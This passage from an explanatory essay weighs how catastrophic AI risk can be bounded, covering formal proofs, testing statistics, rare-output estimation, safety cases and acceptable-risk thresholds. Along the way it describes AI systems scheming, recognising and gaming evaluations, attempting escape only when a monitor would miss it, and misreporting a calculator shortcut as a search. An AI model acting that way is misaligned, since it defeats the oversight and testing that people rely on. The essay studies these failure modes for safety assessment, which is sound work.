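Dickson thinks biology is even less promising. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson objects that this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

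A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the proposal also includes the much narrower task of proving that a machine can't make certain pathogens. A developer could do that with a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to check sequences against it. This is a fair defence of the narrower task, but a list of known pathogens won't stop somebody from making a new one, which a very capable AI might help them invent.

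Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where people know less. Second, every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them visible. Third, an AI could take over only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and if the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it must be possible to model it accurately enough.

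The last answer is weaker than the other two. An AI that wants to take over needs only one plan that works and has to predict only what matters to that plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can read or check.

An AI that searches for gaps can also look for places where the world model is wrong. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. On some memory chips, for example, a program that repeatedly reads one row can change data in the next row, which it has no permission to access. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss extending the proofs down to the chips and building in a way to reveal tampering. Dickson would then ask how a buyer can know that the machine they received matches the one in the proof, which Ammann treats as an open problem.

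Engineers can verify particular programs, though some critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. These critics often cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do some specified thing, such as delete a file. Engineers don't need such a method, because they can prove things about a particular program and refuse to run any program for which they can't find a proof. The designers of the water tank did something similar when they chose a rule that made the proof easy.

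Dung and Mai mention a 2025 argument by the philosopher Marcus Arvan that perfect alignment and perfect interpretability (a full understanding of what an AI has learned) are provably impossible. Even if he is right, limiting the probability of one specified harm requires much less than perfect alignment. Impossibility arguments are therefore a strong objection to a promise that nothing will ever go wrong, but a much weaker one to a claim that a particular risk is bounded.

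A more practical worry is that the guarantee might hold but cover the wrong thing. Dung and Mai warn that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes. The water tank would meet its specification if the valve stayed shut forever, but firefighters might find it empty. Similarly, an AI might provably never injure anyone and still persuade people to hand over control of their institutions.

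Dung and Mai add that companies may not be willing to pay the safety tax on a provably safe system. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to replacing general AI with verified tools. Dalrymple and colleagues hope the cost will fall once good specifications and methods exist, because developers can reuse them for each new system. That seems realistic for firewalls, but much less so for a general assistant, because nobody has managed to write a specification for one.

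### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a good specification and a careful world model could contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small risk estimates. They were responding to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had produced reassuring arguments, but an argument can tell us only how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

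P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a proof puts the risk from an AI at one in a billion. There is a 0.1% chance that the proof misdescribes the world, and in that case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is 100,000 times the figure in the proof, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

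| Risk according to the proof | Chance that the proof misdescribes the world | Risk if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Making the world model ten times as reliable lowers the risk tenfold, but even a proof a thousand times as strong makes no visible difference. The bottom row is the one to worry about with a superintelligence, because such a system might search for the flaw and exploit it.

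The 0.1% figure may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get medication doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those in the background theory, the model and the calculations. Computer-checked proofs remove nearly all mistakes in calculation, but the other two kinds remain. They mention a standard search routine in the programming language Java that contained a bug for nine years. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a version of the routine with a proof of its correctness. Bentley's proof relied on whole numbers having no maximum size, but in a computer they do have one, so the routine failed on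 very long lists.

A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room below it, so almost any correction will be upwards. Ord and colleagues point out that the reverse holds for extremely high estimates. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is only 10% in that case, the overall risk is about 82%. Doubts about arguments therefore count against near-certainty of doom as well as of safety, though 82% would still be a terrible risk.

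A second, independent argument can lower the floor on the risk. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about one in ten million. But two proofs that use the same world model will both fail if that model is wrong, and the risk will stay near one in ten thousand, so the second argument has to rest on different evidence, such as tests of the real system.

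## How low a failure rate can be shown by testing

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous. Its true failure rate may be zero, or it could be one in a thousand and the agent was lucky. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a series of tests with no failures.

### The rule of three

If each task has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 tasks, that is 37% if *p* is 0.1%, but only 0.004% if *p* is 1%, so a rate of 1% is hard to believe. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

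(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a thousand tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This means that an agent with a higher rate would pass all of them less than one time in twenty. The probability that the agent's rate is below 0.3% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to expect before the tests.

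| Claim | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
| Less than one failure in a million tasks | 3 million tasks |
| Less than one failure in 365 billion requests (the filter that may fail once a year) | 1.1 trillion requests |
| Less than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running one system |

A developer who sees one failure needs about 4.7 million tests to claim a failure rate below one in a million, compared with three million if none occur.

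AI developers can test on a scale that few other engineers can match. A company that ran a million copies of an agent at once would collect three billion hours of testing in 125 days, and three million short chats are a tiny part of a day's traffic for a popular chatbot. But a person or another AI has to judge every result. If the judge misses half of all failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the test results doubles.

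### Lessons from critical software

Aircraft engineers met this problem when they began to rely on software to fly planes. The usual requirement for a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two papers in 1993 concluded that nobody could show that software was that reliable.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

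Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the testing time enough, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

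Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record implies for someone who knows nothing else about the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of running for another million. People need good reasons from outside the test to be much more confident than that.

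Extra safeguards don't provide those reasons unless people know they fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But they might actually fail together once in ten million hours, and a century-long test would probably still find no joint failure. Layered AI safeguards raise the same difficulty, because measuring how often they all fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

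### How engineers manage without such tests

Nuclear and aircraft engineers calculate very low failure rates from the failure rates of individual components. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two emergency pumps both fail to start, and records of many thousands of starts show that this kind of pump fails once in 1,000. If the pumps are in separate rooms with separate power supplies, engineers can argue that they fail independently, so both would fail in about one in a million emergencies. They can make this estimate without testing the pumps in a million emergencies.

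They also rely on known physics. A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes can carry 30, so engineers allow for what they don't know by making it stronger than it needs to be. And they change proven designs a little at a time, so most of the evidence about the old design still applies to the new one.

Even so, these methods cover worn-out parts much better than design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement explicitly excluded software faults. Some complex products have proved extremely reliable, but people learned this from years of use. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

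An AI model's learned numbers work only together, so it has no separate parts with their own failure records, as the pumps do. It also lacks the bridge's margin of safety, because it may handle one request well and a nearly identical one badly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Retraining can change any of a model's behaviour, so evidence about one version is a weak guide to the next.

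A developer's good record doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for the chance that a method that has succeeded in all *n* past projects will succeed again, given no other information. That chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one is unsafe.

The equipment around a model is more promising, because power switches and network hardware do have failure records. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for rarely used systems that can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet even their requirement. An automatic shutdown for a data centre might qualify, as long as the tests resembled real emergencies.

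### Estimating failures before they happen

Most safety tests record only whether a model gave a bad answer. But models choose their words partly at random, so each request has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. Its most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

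These hidden probabilities can warn a developer about dangerous answers before any have been seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured them for many requests and found that the highest one grows in a regular pattern as the number of requests increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have about a one-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

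Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding when to investigate further, but poor for certifying that a risk is below a fixed limit.

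The forecasts are also limited. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test requests and later requests from the same source. They didn't study attackers who change their approach when it fails.

Another method, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose an altered version of a model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer. Testers can sample from the altered version and give each such answer a weight of 1/1,000. Angell and colleagues made altered versions by adjusting a model's internal activity to weaken its refusals, which let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from just 500 samples.

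The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has tried to estimate much lower probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random text would make tiny models, with one to four layers, choose a particular next word. They picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running each model on over four billion inputs. They then tested several methods of estimating these probabilities, limiting each method to 65,536 runs.

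Importance sampling did best, but it has to find at least some inputs that cause the failure. If a model misbehaved only when it read a certain 20-digit code, the search would probably find nothing, and the estimated risk would be zero. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the risk without finding an example. They split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

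Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, broke the problem into easier steps. A one-in-a-billion event can be treated as the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before, and a one-in-ten chance is easy to measure. Their method often beat earlier ones when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they should for a catastrophe, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. But they too used very small models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event estimation to 12 larger models, including two frontier ones, but the event it studies is severe consumption of computing resources, not anything like an escape.

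OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, replaying real conversations. It removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and uses the rate of bad replies as a forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and compared the forecasts with what happened after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

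OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change, because many of the rates hardly changed. But the forecasts beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

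OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages by replaying conversations. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. The method can therefore support a probabilistic standard for faults that people can tolerate and fix, but not for a failure that must never happen.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer creates three million tests by rewording 3,000 scenarios. If failure depends only on the scenario, the developer has in effect run 3,000 tests and can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

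The mix of tasks matters just as much. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when something blocks its work, and then only one time in 1,000. If one test in 1,000 contains such an obstacle, the failure rate in testing is one in a million. If one in ten of customers' tasks contains one, the failure rate in use is one in 10,000. Anthropic's four break-ins among 481 million transcripts looked very rare for the same reason.

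A model may also notice that it is taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors. The best scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer a leading model, and OpenAI has since reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

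Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted. The scores could also be too low if a model hid that it recognised a test. And a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

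The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests count, so the highest believable failure rate rises from 3/*n* to

3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*).

If a model passes all of three million tests but recognises 99% of them as tests, its record supports a failure rate below one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises all of them, the record supports no upper limit on the failure rate. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model may misbehave in a test because it believes that nothing is at stake.

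Replaying real conversations helps a great deal with the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and replayed ones 5.1% of the time, but labelled traditional tests as tests almost every time. If the model couldn't tell the replays from real use, it could hardly have behaved better in them on purpose.

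But replays contain only situations that models have already faced, and these don't include a real chance to seize power. An AI that was waiting for such a chance would behave well both in the replays and in ordinary use. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is scheming. If a scheming AI would give itself away in one test out of 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests lower their estimate to about 0.5%. If it would never give itself away, the estimate stays at 10% after any number of tests, because a scheming AI is just as likely as an honest one to produce a clean record.

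To learn more, testers have to stage opportunities to misbehave that the AI believes are real. This is easy for small temptations, such as a password left in a file, but gets harder as the stakes rise. Researchers can also look inside a model. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which adjusting the internal signals linked to recognising tests changed how safely models behaved. Such experiments could reveal that a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, but they require access to its inner workings, which outside testers seldom have.

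### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some regulators of dangerous industries ask for one instead of a list of completed procedures, so the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping from the company's computers in a year. It can't test that directly, but it could test how often the agent tries to escape and how often its monitor misses an attempt. If the agent makes no escape attempt in 300 simulated years of work, that puts the chance of an attempt below 1% a year. If the company stages 300 escapes and the monitor stops every one, that puts the chance of a miss below 1%. Multiplying the two puts the chance of an escape below one in 10,000 a year.

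A few hundred tests can now show what would otherwise take 30,000, as long as the monitor stops real attempts at least as reliably as staged ones. That assumption fails if the agent attempts an escape only when it expects the monitor to miss it. In the worst case, the monitor misses every real attempt, and the company has shown only that the risk is below 1%. The company therefore needs evidence about whether real attempts are harder to stop than staged ones, as well as evidence for each of the two claims. It might ask testers to design escapes that exploit the monitor's known weaknesses, or check whether the agent can predict what the monitor will miss.

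Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence, such as a clean test and a developer's good record, raises confidence, but not dramatically. For AI, there is no agreed way to combine such evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

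Whatever the method, a safety case should give two numbers: an upper limit on the risk and its writers' confidence in that limit. In the example, each 1% limit holds with 95% confidence, so the company can be only about 90% confident that both hold, even before allowing for a flaw in the argument itself. The confidence level matters because, as with a mathematical guarantee, most of the risk can come from the chance that the claim is wrong.

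The case also has to name the model, the tools it can use, the kind of work it does and the date when the claim expires. Li and colleagues want developers to report, alongside each test result, how easily the model recognises that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the riskiest requests after release to forecast how much longer they can safely keep a model running.

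To check whether their confidence is justified, developers can commit to forecasts before they see the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. If a company says it is 95% sure of each of 100 limits on common faults, about five should be wrong. If 30 are, readers should trust its other claims less. A good score on common faults is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable and so nobody can check those forecasts against 100 results.

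## How much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable

A safety case can put an upper limit on a risk, but someone must still decide whether that limit is low enough. Arguments that people take seriously put the highest acceptable risk of human extinction from AI as low as one in a billion a year and as high as 97%. They differ so much partly because some start from the risks people accept from other machines, some from the lives AI might save, and some from the rights of those who would bear the risk.

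### Reactors and airliners

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes Russell as saying that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

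That multiple looks too small for the estimates in the same article, but it could be right if the danger lasts for decades. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the risk at 10%, which is ten million times one in 100 million. Amodei put it at 25%, which is 250 million times one in a billion. But Russell's limit applies to each year, while the chief executives were estimating the total risk from AI. Spread evenly over 50 years, 25% comes to about 0.6% a year, or roughly 600,000 times one in 100 million.

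Russell has since used larger multiples that ignore this difference. Koch's *Germansplaining* reports that Russell said in Munich that AI was "off by a factor of 10m", and Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "10 to 50 million". AI fails his test by a huge margin whichever multiple he uses, so his argument depends more on whether the limit is right.

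His meltdown figure also varies. In The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he said people accept a risk of one in a million a year and some plants achieve one in ten million. The American benchmark is much looser. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A country with 100 reactors that just met this benchmark would average one damaged core a century. The commission called the benchmark useful in 1990 but declined to make it a licensing requirement because risk estimates were too uncertain.

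Core damage doesn't always harm people outside the plant. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. A large release of it is probably closer to what most people mean by a nuclear disaster, and the commission has a separate guideline for that of one in a million per reactor-year.

Russell's step from meltdown to extinction is harder to defend. He makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter, although extinction would kill vastly more people. In 1976 the commission's advisers suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. If such a crash kills 100 people, and the limit should fall in proportion to deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be one in 80 trillion a year.

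The commission also aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, which leads to a far looser limit. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the added risk can be up to one in two million. If we consider only the risk to each person, death by extinction counts the same as death in any other accident, so this standard would allow the same yearly risk of extinction. The nuclear comparison can therefore support a limit of one in two million or one in 80 trillion, depending on whether we look at each person's risk or the total number of deaths.

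Russell also compares AI with natural dangers such as asteroids. He wants the extra risk from AI to be about as low as the risk people already face from these dangers, and settles on one in 100 million a year. This is a reasonable rough background rate, since the fossil record contains five great mass extinctions in roughly 500 million years. But it would be strange to accept a risk from a company merely because there is an equal natural risk.

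Aircraft are Russell's other model. He points out in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that nobody may sell an aeroplane for carrying passengers until it meets safety requirements. The figures for aviation and nuclear power measure quite different things:

| Standard or record | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US benchmark for core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | Severe damage to one reactor's core, even if it harms nobody |
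| US guideline for a large release | 1 in a million a year | A large escape of radioactive material from one reactor |
| Design requirement for airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One type of equipment failure that would destroy the aircraft |
| Airliners' safety record | About 1 in 16 million flights | Fatal accidents from all causes |
| Russell's limit for AI | 1 in 100 million a year | Extinction or loss of control, from all the AI in the world |

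The airliner requirement looks stricter than Russell's limit because it covers only one hour of flight and one type of failure. Engineers traditionally assume that an airliner has about 100 such failure types, so together they could cause one crash in ten million hours. If airlines make 40 million flights a year and have one fatal accident per 16 million flights, two or three fatal accidents will happen every year. People can accept that because the rest of the world survives each crash and investigators learn from it.

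Nobody can currently show that a powerful AI meets Russell's limit. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Even with a mathematical proof, the chance that the proof misdescribes the world would be much larger than the limit. Russell says that companies object to his rule because they don't know how to comply, and he replies that they are in effect denying humanity's right to protect itself. He doesn't call his rule a ban, but it would be one in practice until somebody finds a new kind of evidence. That may be the right policy, but the analogy isn't enough to establish it, because an acceptable risk also depends on the benefits. For example, a patient with a fatal illness will take a drug that no regulator would approve for headaches.

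### Compton's three in a million

Scientists have considered a risk of destroying the world before. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that burned up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about it in *The American Weekly* in 1959.

In the passage quoted by Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he wouldn't have gone ahead if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out "slightly less". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same limit. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) misreports it as one in three million, which is nine times lower, and some other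 accounts misreport it as three in 100,000, which is ten times higher.

Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million, a limit that people often mistake for the physicists' estimate of the danger. Their technical report concluded that a chain reaction in the air was impossible, because the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it. The source of Buck's "slightly less" is unclear.

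A limit of three in a million equals 300 years of risk at Russell's figure of one in 100 million per year. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day. By that measure the limit was easy to justify, provided that the bomb would shorten the war and that we ignore the generations who would never have been born.

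The precedent is weak evidence of what anyone should accept, because it rests on what one man said 14 years later about the risk he would have tolerated during a war in which he feared a German bomb. The public knew nothing about the choice. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws a more modest lesson, that the scientists took a frightening possibility seriously and calculated until they had an answer. Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do the same by calculating their "Compton constant", and puts the danger from highly advanced AI at 90%. But nobody has a theory of how a superintelligence would behave that is as good as the theory of hot gases the bomb's physicists had.

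### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today might reasonably accept an enormous risk. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that went well would give them 1,400. That is roughly how long people would live if their yearly risk of death never rose above that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone instead, building it increases the number of years they can expect to live whenever

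(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below 97%.

This result depends heavily on how much the AI would achieve. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, although people could build it later, when they know more about safety. Bostrom's more detailed models include that option, and in many of them the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

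A simple example shows what a longer delay might cost. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, waiting ten years for it would cost 600 million lives. Suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. That saves 5% of eight billion people, or 400 million lives on average, so people alive today would do better not to wait. The answer changes if future generations count too:

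| Who counts | Lives lost by waiting ten years | Lives saved on average by the lower risk | Cut in risk needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 600 million | 400 million | 7.5 percentage points |
| Also 100 billion future people | 600 million | 5.4 billion | 0.56 points |
| Also 100 trillion future people | 600 million | 5 trillion | 0.0006 points |

Bostrom has argued for both answers. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper deliberately considers only people who already exist.

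Philosophers disagree about whether never being born is bad for possible people. But someone who thinks it isn't bad can still object to the first row of the table, because most people care about what happens after their own death. Gowers wonders whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he believed in a 30% risk and did little about it. The benefits are also far from certain. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths that it would have prevented, and waiting would be better even for people alive today.

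The same arithmetic is a serious objection to Russell's limit. Cutting a risk from one in a million to one in 100 million saves about 8,000 of the people now alive, on average. If making that cut delayed the AI by a year, and the AI would have prevented one in every 1,000 deaths, 60,000 people would die who could have been saved. So the last steps towards Russell's limit are hard to justify unless they are quick, future generations count, or people have rights that a sum of lives leaves out.

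In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher incomes. In one of his examples, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society chooses when to switch it off. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times as rich if they survive.

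For most people, the value of extra money probably falls faster than that as they get richer. If even unlimited wealth would make life only about a sixth better, Jones's society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. By then people are rich enough to care more about staying alive than about getting richer. Jones also finds that they should accept much more risk if AI makes them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

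### Who may take the risk

A patient can agree to dangerous surgery, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whom a superintelligence might kill whether they accept the risk. Russell told The Diary Of A CEO that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone, and asked, "Did they ask us? No." A round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death, so a 25% risk would be worse. He also blames governments for letting private companies take such a gamble, which he calls "a total dereliction of duty" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

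Even if the gamble were good for people on average, it could be bad for many of them. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everybody's life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain expected years at any risk below 71%, but a ten-year-old with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. At a risk of 50%, a society that decided by adding up everyone's expected years might take the gamble, benefiting its oldest members at the expense of its children. The people who run AI companies also stand to make fortunes, but they face no more danger than anyone else.

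Taken literally, a right not to face risks without one's consent would rule out almost every activity. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it. Getting consent from all eight billion people would be impossible, and those who would die during a delay to advanced AI haven't consented to the delay either. We therefore can't derive an acceptable level of risk from consent alone.

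It is more useful as a demand about how the decision is made. People accept the small risk from aircraft overhead partly because elected governments set the rules, nearly everyone can benefit from flying, and victims' families can claim compensation. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and one country's voters can't accept that risk on behalf of another's. The case for an international decision is therefore stronger than for any ordinary technology. Such a decision might suit the companies too, since Russell believes each of their chief executives would like to stop racing but can't do so alone.

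### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. American nuclear regulators use the similar phrase "as low as reasonably achievable". On this approach, a developer that could cheaply halve a one-in-a-million risk would have to do so, even if one in a million would otherwise be acceptable.

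In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers combined this rule with two fixed limits. A risk above the upper limit would be unacceptable whatever the benefits, and plants would aim for the lower one. Beyond that, plant owners would still have to make any safety improvement that cost less than $5 million per early death prevented. The advisers also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths.

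A cost limit of this kind would rule out few safeguards against extinction. A safeguard that cut the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 people on average, so at $5 million per life it would be worth $40 billion. One that cut the risk by a percentage point would be worth $400 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. Homeland Security Newswire complains that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any cost seems tolerable. In Bostrom's calculation, the prospect of 1,400-year lives makes almost any risk seem tolerable. Both calculations multiply a huge and uncertain benefit by a probability that nobody knows well.

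The rule can also permit too much risk. If the lowest risk a company can reach at any reasonable cost is 5%, then 5% is as low as reasonably practicable. The upper limit is meant to prevent this, so the rule is safe only if people set that limit first.

Regulators also have to consider what happens if nobody uses the technology. The commission decided in 1986 that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. Its advisers had estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. A country that rejects a reactor and burns coal instead may therefore lose more lives.

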